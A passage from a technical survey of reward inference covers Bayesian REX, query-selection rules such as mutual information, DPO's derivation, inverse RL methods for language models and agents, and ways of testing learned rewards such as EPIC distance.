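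T-REX gives a single reward. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, introduced Bayesian REX, which gives a distribution over rewards:

1. Train a reward network, for instance with T-REX, and freeze every layer except the last. The reward of a state is then $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the output of the frozen layers.
2. Add up $\phi(s)$ along each demonstration and store the totals $\Phi_\tau$.
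3. Sample $w$ with Markov chain Monte Carlo, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The return of each demonstration is now a single dot product, $w \cdot \Phi_\tau$.

On a laptop, this produced 100,000 sampled rewards for an Atari game in about five minutes. Brown and Niekum estimate that standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of reinforcement learning for one sample. That is about 12 million times as long per sample. The comparison leaves out the time to train the network and assumes that standard Bayesian IRL trains a new policy from scratch for each sample, but correcting for either would not come close to eliminating the difference.

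Brown and Niekum report that the resulting Atari policies, learned from screen images without the game score, were competitive with those of a leading method that learns a single reward. They also used the samples to compute high-probability lower bounds on a policy's return. These bounds helped rank policies when the true reward was unknown, and the researchers suggest they could help detect reward hacking. Bayesian REX was applied to Atari games years before QVIRL, although it learned from rankings instead of the demonstrators' actions.

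Bayesian REX is fast because it treats only the last layer as uncertain. If the frozen layers don't represent tilt, no sampled reward will penalise it, and the samples may still agree.

### Mutual information

Comparisons make rewards easy to fit, but people have to provide the answers. An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, and a badly chosen question can yield almost none. Even at one bit per answer, telling 1,000 candidate rewards apart takes at least ten questions, and more if the person makes mistakes.

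The most common rule for choosing questions is to maximise mutual information, the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Uncertainty here means entropy, $H(w) = -\mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(w)]$. For a question with answer $q$, the expected drop is

$$I(q; w) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(w \mid q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{w,q}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(w \mid q)}{p(w)}\right].$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(w \mid q)/p(w)$ equals $p(q \mid w)/p(q)$. Substituting this gives

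$$I(q; w) = \sum_q \mathbb{E}_w\left[p(q \mid w) \log_2 \frac{p(q \mid w)}{p(q)}\right] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big],$$

where $p(q)$ is the average of $p(q \mid w)$ over the learner's current beliefs. The learner can estimate both terms from sampled rewards, without working out its beliefs after each possible answer. $H(q)$ measures how hard the answer is to predict now, and the second term measures how hard it would be to predict if the learner knew the reward. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person finds easy.

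Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to worry about spills or about breakage. The reward is minus the tilt in the first case and minus the height in the second. One question compares a level motion at height 2 with a motion at height 0 with a tilt of 2. The person picks the level motion with probability 0.88 if they worry about spills and 0.12 if they worry about breakage. The average is 0.5, so $H(q)$ is 1 bit. If the robot knew the reward, it would still have 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so the mutual information is 0.47 bits.

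Another question compares a level motion with a tilted one at the same height. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.5, which average 0.69, so $H(q)$ is 0.89 bits. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.76 bits, because a person who worries about breakage has to guess. The question therefore provides only 0.13 bits of information.

Under volume removal, an earlier rule, the learner asks the question that eliminates as much of its belief as possible, whichever answer the person gives. This question maximises the smaller of the two values of $\mathbb{E}_w[1 - p(q \mid w)]$, one for each answer $q$. The table also includes a useless question, in which both motions are the same.

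| Question | P(first) if spills | P(first) if breakage | Mutual information | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level and high, or tilted and low | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 bits | 0.50 |
| Level or tilted, at the same height | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 bits | 0.31 |
| Two identical motions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

Volume removal favours questions whose answers are unpredictable, even when they are unpredictable only because the person can't tell the options apart. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, it scores such a useless question as highly as the best one. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use mutual information instead, citing earlier experiments in which it gave consistently better results.

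Both rules can be slow because, after each answer, the person has to wait while the learner samples rewards again and searches for the next question. Participants in an earlier study complained about this delay. Biyik and colleagues therefore choose several questions at once. Picking the top few by mutual information would often give near-duplicates, so they sample batches with a determinantal point process, which rarely selects similar questions together. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing two questions together is proportional to $1 - s^2$, where $s$ is their similarity, so a pair with a similarity of 0.9 is about a fifth as likely as an unrelated pair. Batches also let several people answer in parallel, but the learner needs more questions in total because it can't use one answer to choose the next question in the same batch.

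### Differences that affect behaviour

Mutual information counts information about every reward parameter equally, even if some parameters never affect what the robot does. Suppose the robot is also unsure which of two shelves the person prefers, and the person would answer a question about shelves correctly 95% of the time. That question scores 0.71 bits, more than the spill question's 0.47. But if the robot will work in a kitchen with only one shelf, the answer won't affect what it does.

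The maximum-regret rule, from 2020, selects two plausible rewards for which the best trajectory under each does badly under the other, then asks the person to choose between those two trajectories. Information directed reward learning, from 2021, selects questions that reveal the differences in return among policies that might be optimal. Both focus on uncertainty that could change the robot's behaviour. However, the learner needs optimal trajectories or policies for many candidate rewards, and finding them requires the solver calls that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

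Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid most of those calls. The designer supplies a function $f(w, w')$ that measures how well two rewards agree on whatever matters, and the learner picks the question after which two rewards drawn from its updated beliefs would agree most:

$$\max_Q \; \sum_q \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[p(q \mid w)\, p(q \mid w')\, f(w, w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[p(q \mid w)\big]}.$$

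Here $w$ and $w'$ are samples from the current beliefs. Bayes' rule gives a factor of $p(q \mid w)/p(q)$ for each, and averaging over answers cancels one $p(q)$. The learner can therefore use the same samples to score every question.

In the kitchen example, let $f$ be 0 if two rewards lead to the same motion in the new kitchen and $-1$ if they don't. Two rewards drawn from the robot's initial beliefs lead to different motions half the time. The shelf question leaves this rate unchanged, but the spill question lowers it to 21%, so the robot asks about spills. Mutual information is the special case where $f$ is the log of the updated belief in $w$.

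Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of $f$. One checks whether two rewards predict the same answers, another uses a standard distance between rewards that ignores shaping, and the last uses Balakrishnan and colleagues' $\rho$ projection. None requires a solver, but the first and last need sample trajectories from the environment where the robot will work. In one test, the learner asked about the motions of a robot arm feeding a patient, then transferred the reward to a different model of arm. In another, it learned to judge writing from comments in a veterinary forum, then transferred the reward to a philosophy forum. The new rule beat mutual information in both, and by up to 85% across all the experiments. However, the answers were simulated, and the researchers didn't compare the rule with maximum regret or information directed reward learning.

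### Asking about the current policy

The learner often trains a policy while it is still asking questions, and the most useful question then depends on what the policy can already do. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot trying to grasp blocks while the person answers questions about not hurting people. The answers improve the reward in general but don't help the robot with grasping. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment and offer it as an explanation for earlier findings that carefully chosen questions often did little better than random ones.

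A standard rule for choosing questions selects the clips on which several reward networks disagree most. In a simple navigation task, many of these clips came from places that the current policy no longer visited.

To fix this, Hu and colleagues choose clips at random from the last few trajectories, usually the last ten. They also take half of the policy's training data from these trajectories, and cut each labelled clip into many shorter ones to get more training examples. On all six simulated locomotion tasks, this method clearly outperformed two others that ask about disagreements, with the same number of answers. Asking about recent behaviour helped by itself, but the full gain also required the change to the policy's training data. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the whole history instead. A script with access to the true reward answered all the questions.

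A reward learned from questions about recent behaviour is accurate mainly in the states the policy has recently visited. On some tasks, policies learned faster from it than from the true reward, and on one they reached a higher score, so an accurate estimate of what the person wants isn't necessarily the best reward for training. Asking only about recent behaviour is a poor choice for an engineer who needs a reward that transfers to a new robot, because it leaves out most of the situations that robot might encounter.

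### How many questions the rules save

Good questions matter most when each one takes a lot of the person's time. With assistive devices such as exoskeletons, the person has to walk in the device at each new setting before comparing it with the previous one. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, allow two minutes per question. Their learner has to infer at once how a setting affects the user, measured by several outcomes such as effort, and which outcomes the user prefers.

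Their rule, boundary lookahead, evaluates each setting that the device could try next. It predicts the outcome and the user's answer, then calculates how much could still be learned about the reward from other settings, counting only those whose comparison with the current setting is hard to predict. It picks the setting expected to leave the least to learn. A question can therefore be useful because it reveals a preference or because it improves predictions of how the device affects the user.

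In a simulation with 30 artificial users and eight outcomes, the learner had to predict preferences with an error of at most 10%. This took 958 questions when they were chosen at random, 563 when they were chosen by mutual information, and 413 when they were chosen by boundary lookahead. At about two minutes per question, boundary lookahead would save each user about 18 hours compared with random questions, but would still take almost 14 hours. The number of questions depends heavily on how fine the distinctions need to be. When the test left out pairs that the user would rate almost equally, boundary lookahead needed about 50 questions.

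Mutual information also became less useful as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it concentrates on regions with little data, where candidate rewards disagree only because they extrapolate differently. Reaching 10% error with fewer questions didn't always lead to a better final setting. When the device could use any setting, mutual information and boundary lookahead led to about equally good choices, and boundary lookahead was better only when new limits ruled out some settings. The study included no human trials.

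Uncertainty is difficult to measure in large networks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies a Laplace approximation to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters in the small language model it tests. This approximates the distribution over these parameters with a normal distribution centred on the best fit, whose width depends on how sharply the loss rises around that point. Like Bayesian REX, the method ignores uncertainty in the other layers. The learner draws a reward function from this distribution and picks the response that scores highest. It then compares that response with a strong rival, one that makes the outcome of the comparison most uncertain, or one that balances strength and uncertainty.

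With 1,400 comparisons, this raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 56.1% to 59.7%, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, accuracy reached 63.5%, compared with 54.9% for randomly sampled pairs, but in a single run. Guessing would score 50%, and accuracy with random pairs was lower with more data, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Cercola and colleagues used another reward model instead of people to answer the questions.

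### Producing informative trajectories

All these rules need a set of trajectories to choose from. The best question in the cup example needs one motion that is level but high and another that is tilted but low. Random torques on a seven-joint arm would produce neither, and a person comparing two clips of a flailing arm can reveal little about how much they care about spills or breakage. The learner can get suitable motions by planning the best motion for each of the two candidate rewards, which takes two solver calls. Planning for 20 sampled rewards before each of 50 questions would take 1,000 solver calls, five times as many as the cup engineer's IRL method needed.

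Biyik and colleagues describe two ways to choose questions. One searches for the pair of action sequences with the highest mutual information, which requires a model of the dynamics and a new optimisation for every question. The other builds questions from a pool of stored trajectories, which is faster but limits the questions to trajectories already in the pool.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, use a pool and make no environment queries, but they need reinforcement learning to choose from it. Their method trains two reward networks on the answers so far, then uses offline reinforcement learning to train a value function for each. It looks for the two trajectories on which the value functions $V_1$ and $V_2$ disagree most about which is better:

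$$\max_{\tau_1, \tau_2} \; \Big| \big(V_1(\tau_1) - V_2(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_1(\tau_2) - V_2(\tau_2)\big) \Big|.$$

If $V_1$ assigns two trajectories values of 10 and 4 while $V_2$ assigns them 5 and 9, the score is 10. If $V_1$ is 5 points higher than $V_2$ on both trajectories, the score is zero because both functions give the same difference between the trajectories. Using values instead of rewards focuses the questions on situations that lead to high returns. After the last answer, OPRIDE trains a final policy and discounts future rewards more heavily where its value estimates differ.

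With ten questions per task, OPRIDE scored an average of 67 on ten simulated manipulation tasks (the paper's table gives 65.3, but its ten scores average 67.3). Information directed reward learning averaged 57, and choosing questions on which reward networks disagree averaged 30. A further test on seven tasks changed only the way of choosing questions. Random questions averaged 58, reward disagreement 57 and OPRIDE's rule 83. This test is much better evidence for the rule than the first comparison, because all three versions used the same extra discounting.

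OPRIDE's scores don't come only from the answers to its questions. On an object-pushing task, a policy trained by the same offline algorithm with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, compared with OPRIDE's 59.1. Offline algorithms tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, which can be good enough without any reward. Over the seven tasks where Yang and colleagues tried this, a zero reward averaged 37 and OPRIDE averaged 60.

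They also tested OPRIDE with human answers on five Atari games, where it had the highest score in every game. This took far more than ten questions, since 15 people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game.

OPRIDE's computation grows quickly with the number of questions because it retrains the value functions after every answer. The paper's settings use 10,000 training steps for the first question, 20,000 for the second, and so on. If each round starts from scratch, ten questions take 550,000 steps and 100 questions take about 50 million. The ten-question runs took about an hour per task on one graphics card.

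Building the pool also required a competent policy. Of the 1,000 trajectories for each manipulation task, 50 came from a script written to perform the task, with noise added to its actions. The other 950 came from the same noisy script with most of its actions replaced by random ones. Without such a script, someone would have to plan trajectories, train a policy or collect demonstrations before asking the first useful question.

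## Reward inference for language models

A pre-trained language model can already write fluent responses, so developers can ask people to compare its outputs without first building a pool of trajectories. Developers infer rewards for these models to make their responses more helpful, safer or more often correct. They infer the rewards from comparisons between responses or from demonstrations, which are examples of good responses. The partition function cancels for comparisons but not for demonstrations.

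### Text generation as a control problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) describes this as an MDP in which the policy is the language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and an action is the next token. Each action simply adds that token to the text, so the dynamics are deterministic and known.

For a prompt $x$, the partition function $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Dynamic programming doesn't help here because it saves work only when trajectories share states. The state contains the whole text so far, so once two responses differ in a token, they never reach the same state again.

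For language models, a solver call is a fine-tuning run with reinforcement learning. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary run on maths problems took 9 hours on eight GPUs for a small model with 3 billion parameters. If each of the cup engineer's 200 reward updates needed such a run, training would take 75 days. Environment queries are generated tokens, which require computation but no robot or simulator, unless the model is acting as an agent in an outside environment.

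### Direct preference optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward $r(x,y)$ to people's comparisons of responses, using the Bradley-Terry model. They then fine-tune the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the new model close to the reference model. (Papers on language models usually write $\beta$ for the weight that is $1/\beta$ here.)

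RLHF already needs only one solver call. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs none and has no separate reward model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out, has four steps:

1. Find the best policy for a given reward. The objective above equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\big[\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big]$, where
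$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(\beta r(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(\beta r(x,y)\big).$$
The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:
$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x).$$
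3. Substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels.
4. Replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximise the likelihood of people's choices. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is
$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

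Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is $0.5e + 0.3e^2 + 0.2 \approx 3.78$, and the best policy chooses the responses with probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The log-ratios are −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z \approx 1.33$, so the differences between the log-ratios equal the differences between the true rewards.

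Each training step requires only the probabilities of two stored responses under two models, so the learner doesn't generate text or call a solver. According to *Direct Preference Optimization*, the method performs as well as or better than existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no tuning.

### The limits of the cancellation

Because $\log Z(x)$ cancels, comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so an engineer can't use the log-ratios to find out which prompts the model answers worst. Omitting $\log Z(x)$ doesn't change which policy is best, because the term is the same for every response to a prompt. This answers Wu and colleagues' objection that, without the term, the log-ratio is a biased reward for training a policy.

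Wu and colleagues' other objection is that DPO treats a whole response as one action and so can't handle reasoning in several steps. The derivation in *2D-DPO* (2024) gives each token its own reward and reaches a similar result:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V_{\text{soft}}(s_0) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The soft value of the prompt replaces $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)$ and cancels in the same way. DPO can therefore handle rewards for individual steps, but comparisons of complete responses can't show which step the reward belongs to. If a maths solution goes wrong in its third line, the penalty could belong to that line or to the final answer. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response, so moving reward between the tokens of a response is a form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

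The closed form depends on the penalty, because without it the best policy always picks the highest-scoring response, and its probabilities can't be used to recover the other responses' rewards. The cancellation also requires both responses to start from the same prompt, and the token version requires deterministic dynamics. When an agent clicks a link on a website, for example, the page that loads may vary. Each random transition then adds a term equal to the value of the page that loaded minus the average value of the possible pages, and these terms don't cancel between two trajectories.

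Even when the formula applies, the log-ratio may be a poor estimate of the reward for responses unlike those in the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how well its policies generalise compared with policies trained on an explicit reward.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

A demonstration contains one response, so there is nothing to subtract. Its log-likelihood under the best policy for $r$ is

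$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \beta r(x,y) - \log Z(x).$$

Substituting DPO's log-ratio for the reward makes $Z(x)$ equal to 1, but it reduces the expression to $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Maximising this is supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning for language models. To go beyond supervised fine-tuning, the learner needs a separate reward model or a further assumption about the reward.

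*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts ML-IRL, using a separate reward model. Each round fine-tunes the language model for a limited time, then trains the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, treating each demonstration as preferred to the language model's own response.

That loss differs from the likelihood that ML-IRL maximises. With unlimited data and full training, it would give the same reward as GAIL's discriminator output, which becomes flat once the model matches the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues ran only two rounds in their larger experiment, so training may have stopped well before that point.

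That experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a dialogue dataset. The main comparison was with SPIN, which also pairs demonstrations with the model's own responses but trains with DPO, so its reward is a log-ratio. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, and MT-Bench scores the policy's conversation out of 10.

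| Method | RewardBench, average | RewardBench, safety | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 62.2% | 5.37 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 43.8% | 61.7% | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 38.9% | 52.0% | 3.29 |
| Separate reward, round 1 | 68.5% | 50.2% | 6.33 |
| Separate reward, round 2 | 69.8% | 48.9% | 6.60 |

The separate reward model is much better than SPIN's log-ratio at judging responses, although SPIN's second round clearly went wrong, which makes the gap look larger. On safety questions, the learned reward got worse with each round and ended no better than guessing. Demonstrations of ordinary helpful dialogue may contain little information about when to refuse. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead use demonstrations that cover seven categories of harm and learn a reward model for each. They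 report better safety than all their baselines without a loss of usefulness.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise posts. GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of a model nearly seven times as large, and preferred the smaller model's 24% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 33% after IRL. The 10,000 demonstrations came from the larger model, which had learned from human comparisons through RLHF. The experiment therefore relied indirectly on those comparisons and doesn't show that demonstrations can replace them.

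### rePIRL

Wu and colleagues want rewards for the individual steps of a solution, which tell a model more than whether its final answer is correct. Developers call a model that supplies such rewards a process reward model. Their method, rePIRL, estimates $Z$ by importance sampling with the current policy, as guided cost learning does on robots. A response $\tau$ has the weight

$$w = \frac{\exp r_\phi(\tau)}{\pi_\theta(\tau)},$$

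where $r_\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of its token rewards. Each update works as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a checker marks the final answers.
2. Correct solutions join the expert's demonstrations, and only the failed ones count as samples from the policy.
3. The reward model raises the average token reward of the demonstrations and lowers the weighted average for the failed solutions.
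4. The policy takes a reinforcement learning step on a mixture of correctness and the learned reward, with weights of 1 and either 0.05 or 0.1.

Long responses make the weights extremely uneven. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.1, a solution of 500 tokens has a log-probability of −50 and one of 1,000 tokens has −100. Unless the shorter solution's total reward is about 50 higher, one of the two gets almost all the weight. Wu and colleagues compute the weights as logarithms and normalise them within each batch, which prevents numerical errors but doesn't make the weights more even. They report that weighting still worked better than training the policy more between reward updates.

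Step 2 departs further from IRL. $Z$ includes both good and bad responses, so it can't be estimated from a sample of failures. The reward model instead learns to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, using labels that demonstrations alone don't provide.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the demonstrations, four solutions to each of 7,000 maths problems and 7,000 coding problems. The table gives the average percentage of test problems solved on the first attempt. KTO is a successor to DPO, PRIME uses log-ratios as step-level rewards, and RLOO is the same reinforcement learning algorithm with correctness as its only reward.

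| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| KTO | 26.3 | 22.9 | 33.3 | 34.5 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| RLOO | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning on Claude's solutions made both models worse, while rePIRL had the highest average in every column. But rePIRL's gain over RLOO in maths is fragile. For the 3B model it is 1.8 points (the paper's text says 2.8), and about three quarters of it comes from AIME 2024, where rePIRL solved three of the 30 problems and RLOO one. The lead shrank to 0.7 points when Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem instead of taking the model's most likely one. rePIRL's average fell to 31.7, the same as RLOO's, when the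 demonstrations didn't include the policy's own correct solutions.

The learned reward carries some information by itself. Training the 3B model on it without the correctness reward raised the model's score on one maths test from 46.0 to 59.6. rePIRL updates the reward and the policy together, which reduces the solver calls to roughly one longer fine-tuning run. The full method took 13.3 hours on the 3B maths task, compared with 14.6 for PRIME and 9 for RLOO.

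### Inverse process reward models

A language model that acts as an agent makes decisions over many turns, and it can't predict exactly how its environment will respond. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, treats each turn as one action, made up of some written reasoning and a command. His method, InversePRM, writes the reward through the Q-values of the current policy:

$$r(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

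This is the inverse Bellman step again, but it uses the current policy's next action instead of the best one. In each round, the agent plays through tasks, and the learner adds the results to those from all earlier policies. The learner trains $Q$ so that the difference $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$ is high for the expert's turns and low for the agent's. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy to choose turns with high Q-values.

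The classifier replaces the partition function, and the Q-values simplify the reinforcement learning. With an ordinary one-step reward, the learner would have to solve the whole task again after each reward update. Because $Q$ includes later consequences, the policy only has to improve one turn at a time, which standard RLHF software can do. The agent still has to query the environment in every round.

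Choudhury tested InversePRM on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and the 10,000 demonstrations came from a trained expert agent with 8 billion parameters. On unfamiliar games, the agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. Supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations reached 63.4%, and the expert reached 91.0%. A related method that learns from task success instead of demonstrations reached 73.9% after one round, using 70,000 recorded attempts to InversePRM's 10,000. It reached 88.1% after three rounds, so demonstrations mainly reduced the number of environment queries and didn't lead to a better agent.

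### Variational Bayesian IRL for tokens

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also avoids environment queries, by adapting AVRIL to text. Its method, AVA, adds two outputs to a language model: a Q-value for every possible next token and a normal distribution for the reward at each step. The Boltzmann likelihood then needs a sum over only the vocabulary, which a language model already computes for each token. AVA differs from supervised fine-tuning because it includes AVRIL's consistency term, which ties the Q-values to the reward distribution. When training on comparisons between responses, AVA also lowers the likelihood of the rejected response and pushes its final reward below that of the preferred one.

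With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and demonstrations of general instructions, AVA's responses beat those of supervised fine-tuning 58.1% of the time and lost 34.7%. With maths demonstrations, AVA won 47.0% of the time and lost 43.3%. With comparisons instead of demonstrations, AVA and DPO performed almost equally. On a summarisation task, for example, AVA won 44.9% of the time and lost 44.1%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that AVA offers little improvement over DPO when it trains the language model directly.

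They also trained small reward models on only the preferred half of the comparison data, and these predicted people's choices about as well as Bradley-Terry models trained on both halves. This would be strong evidence for learning from demonstrations, but five of the six accuracies match, to two decimal places, those of a variant that did use the comparisons, so the table may contain a copying error. The tests use only the average reward, so they don't show whether AVA's uncertainty is more reliable than AVRIL's.

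### Interactionless IRL

AVA still trains a policy alongside the reward. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue that this coupling is wasteful because developers have to repeat the work for each new model and can't easily inspect or correct what the model has learned. DPO is their clearest example, since it stores people's preferences in the policy's weights.

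They propose learning a score $E(s)$ for how well a state fits the expert data, then converting it to a reward with an adjustable increasing function $g$. Leaving out a weight that changes over time, the objective is

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_E}\big[g(E(s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_{\text{neg}}}\big[g(E(s))\big],$$

where $D_E$ is the expert data and $D_{\text{neg}}$ is an optional set of bad examples. Nothing in this formula requires a policy, a solver or an environment. People and automated tests would then look for mistakes in the reward and correct them before anyone trains a model on it.

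However, the score measures how typical a state is, which isn't the same as how much the expert wants it. Wantlin and colleagues' agent spent most of its time in a state it was trying to leave, which could be inferred only by using the partition function. In text, a polite opening sentence would score well because experts often write one, while an unusual but correct answer could score badly. Bad examples, when available, can correct some of these errors. Without them, the objective as written is highest when every state gets a high score, so the model has to be designed to give unfamiliar states low scores.

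Malomgré and Simoens illustrate the idea in a three-dimensional toy world, where a model trained on a few expert samples wrongly extends the reward to one region and a correction removes the error. For language models, they suggest building the reward on features extracted from text and using it to discard bad lines of reasoning as the model writes, but they report no experiments.

rePIRL provides better evidence that a reward for language models can be reused, even though it learns the reward and policy together. Wu and colleagues froze a reward model they had trained with Qwen3-4B and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on another set of maths problems, without a reward for correct answers. The new policy did about as well as one trained on correctness, although they had to add a penalty for badly formatted answers to limit reward hacking. They trained and reused the reward with the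 same base model, so the test doesn't show that it would work with a different one.

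## Testing a cheaply inferred reward

Wu and colleagues tested their frozen reward by training a new policy on it. This is the most common test of an inferred reward, but it requires a full solver call. Researchers who avoided solver calls during inference must therefore make at least one to check whether avoiding them made the reward worse. Yu and colleagues warn that the policy's score also depends on the optimiser and on randomness in the environment, and that one kind of test is often not enough.

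### Retraining a policy

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a retrained policy's score can be a misleading test of the inferred reward. The policy may score poorly on a good reward because training failed, or score well on a bad one because many rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment. For example, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner infers the order A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. The mistake affects behaviour only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C instead of B.

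Their main experiment used a maze in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in one maze, then used them to train new policies in that maze and in a second one with the wall moved. All the training data came from a program with access to the true reward. The table gives average returns, where higher (closer to zero) is better, and the EPIC distance from the true reward. The next part of this section explains EPIC distance.

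| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside the reward | Retrained, same maze | Retrained, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | none | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | none | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | none | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards were as good as policies trained on the true reward, but the rewards were useless for training a new policy, even in the same maze. AIRL's rewards also did badly in TRIRL's transfer tests. A good score for the original policy therefore doesn't show that the reward is sound.

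### One altered transition

A reward can fail in a new environment even if it predicts the expert's behaviour perfectly in the old one. Suppose an arm holding a cup can slide it onto a tray, lift it onto a counter or drop it on the floor. Whatever the arm does next ends the task. The true reward comes on that last step and depends on where the cup is. The learned reward gives the discounted amount straight away, for the command itself. It equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, stored by state and action. With $\gamma = 0.9$:

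| Action | Leads to | True reward (first step, last step) | Learned reward (first step, last step) | Value under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | Tray | 0, 10 | 9, 0 | 9 |
| Lift | Counter | 0, 5 | 4.5, 0 | 4.5 |
| Drop | Floor | 0, −20 | −18, 0 | −18 |

Under either reward, a Boltzmann expert with $\beta = 1$ slides the cup about 99% of the time. If someone then moves the tray, sliding the cup sends it to the floor. The true reward for sliding is now −18, so the arm should lift the cup instead. The learned reward for sliding is still 9, so an agent trained on it will push the cup off the edge.

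### Distances between rewards

If the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, a researcher can compare the learned reward with it directly. Plain correlation is a poor measure because shaping changes it. In the tray example, the correlation over the steps of the three motions is −0.01, and it would be the same if the learner had stored the shaping by next state, even though that reward would still work after the tray moved. A high correlation does not guarantee a useful reward either, as loop-free IRL's reward for the large maze showed.

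Gleave and colleagues' distance, equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC), removes the shaping first. It replaces each reward by

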